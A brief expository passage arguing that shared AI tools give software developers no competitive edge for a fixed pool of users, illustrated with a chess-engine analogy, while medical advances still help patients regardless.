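Faster work would not solve a shortage of users. People have only so much time to use software, so new programs largely compete for the same users. A developer with the only powerful AI might win many of them, but if every developer had the same AI, none would gain an advantage from it, just as two copies of Komodo would each score 0.5 against the other. A new medicine, however, can help patients even if every rival laboratory has the same AI.
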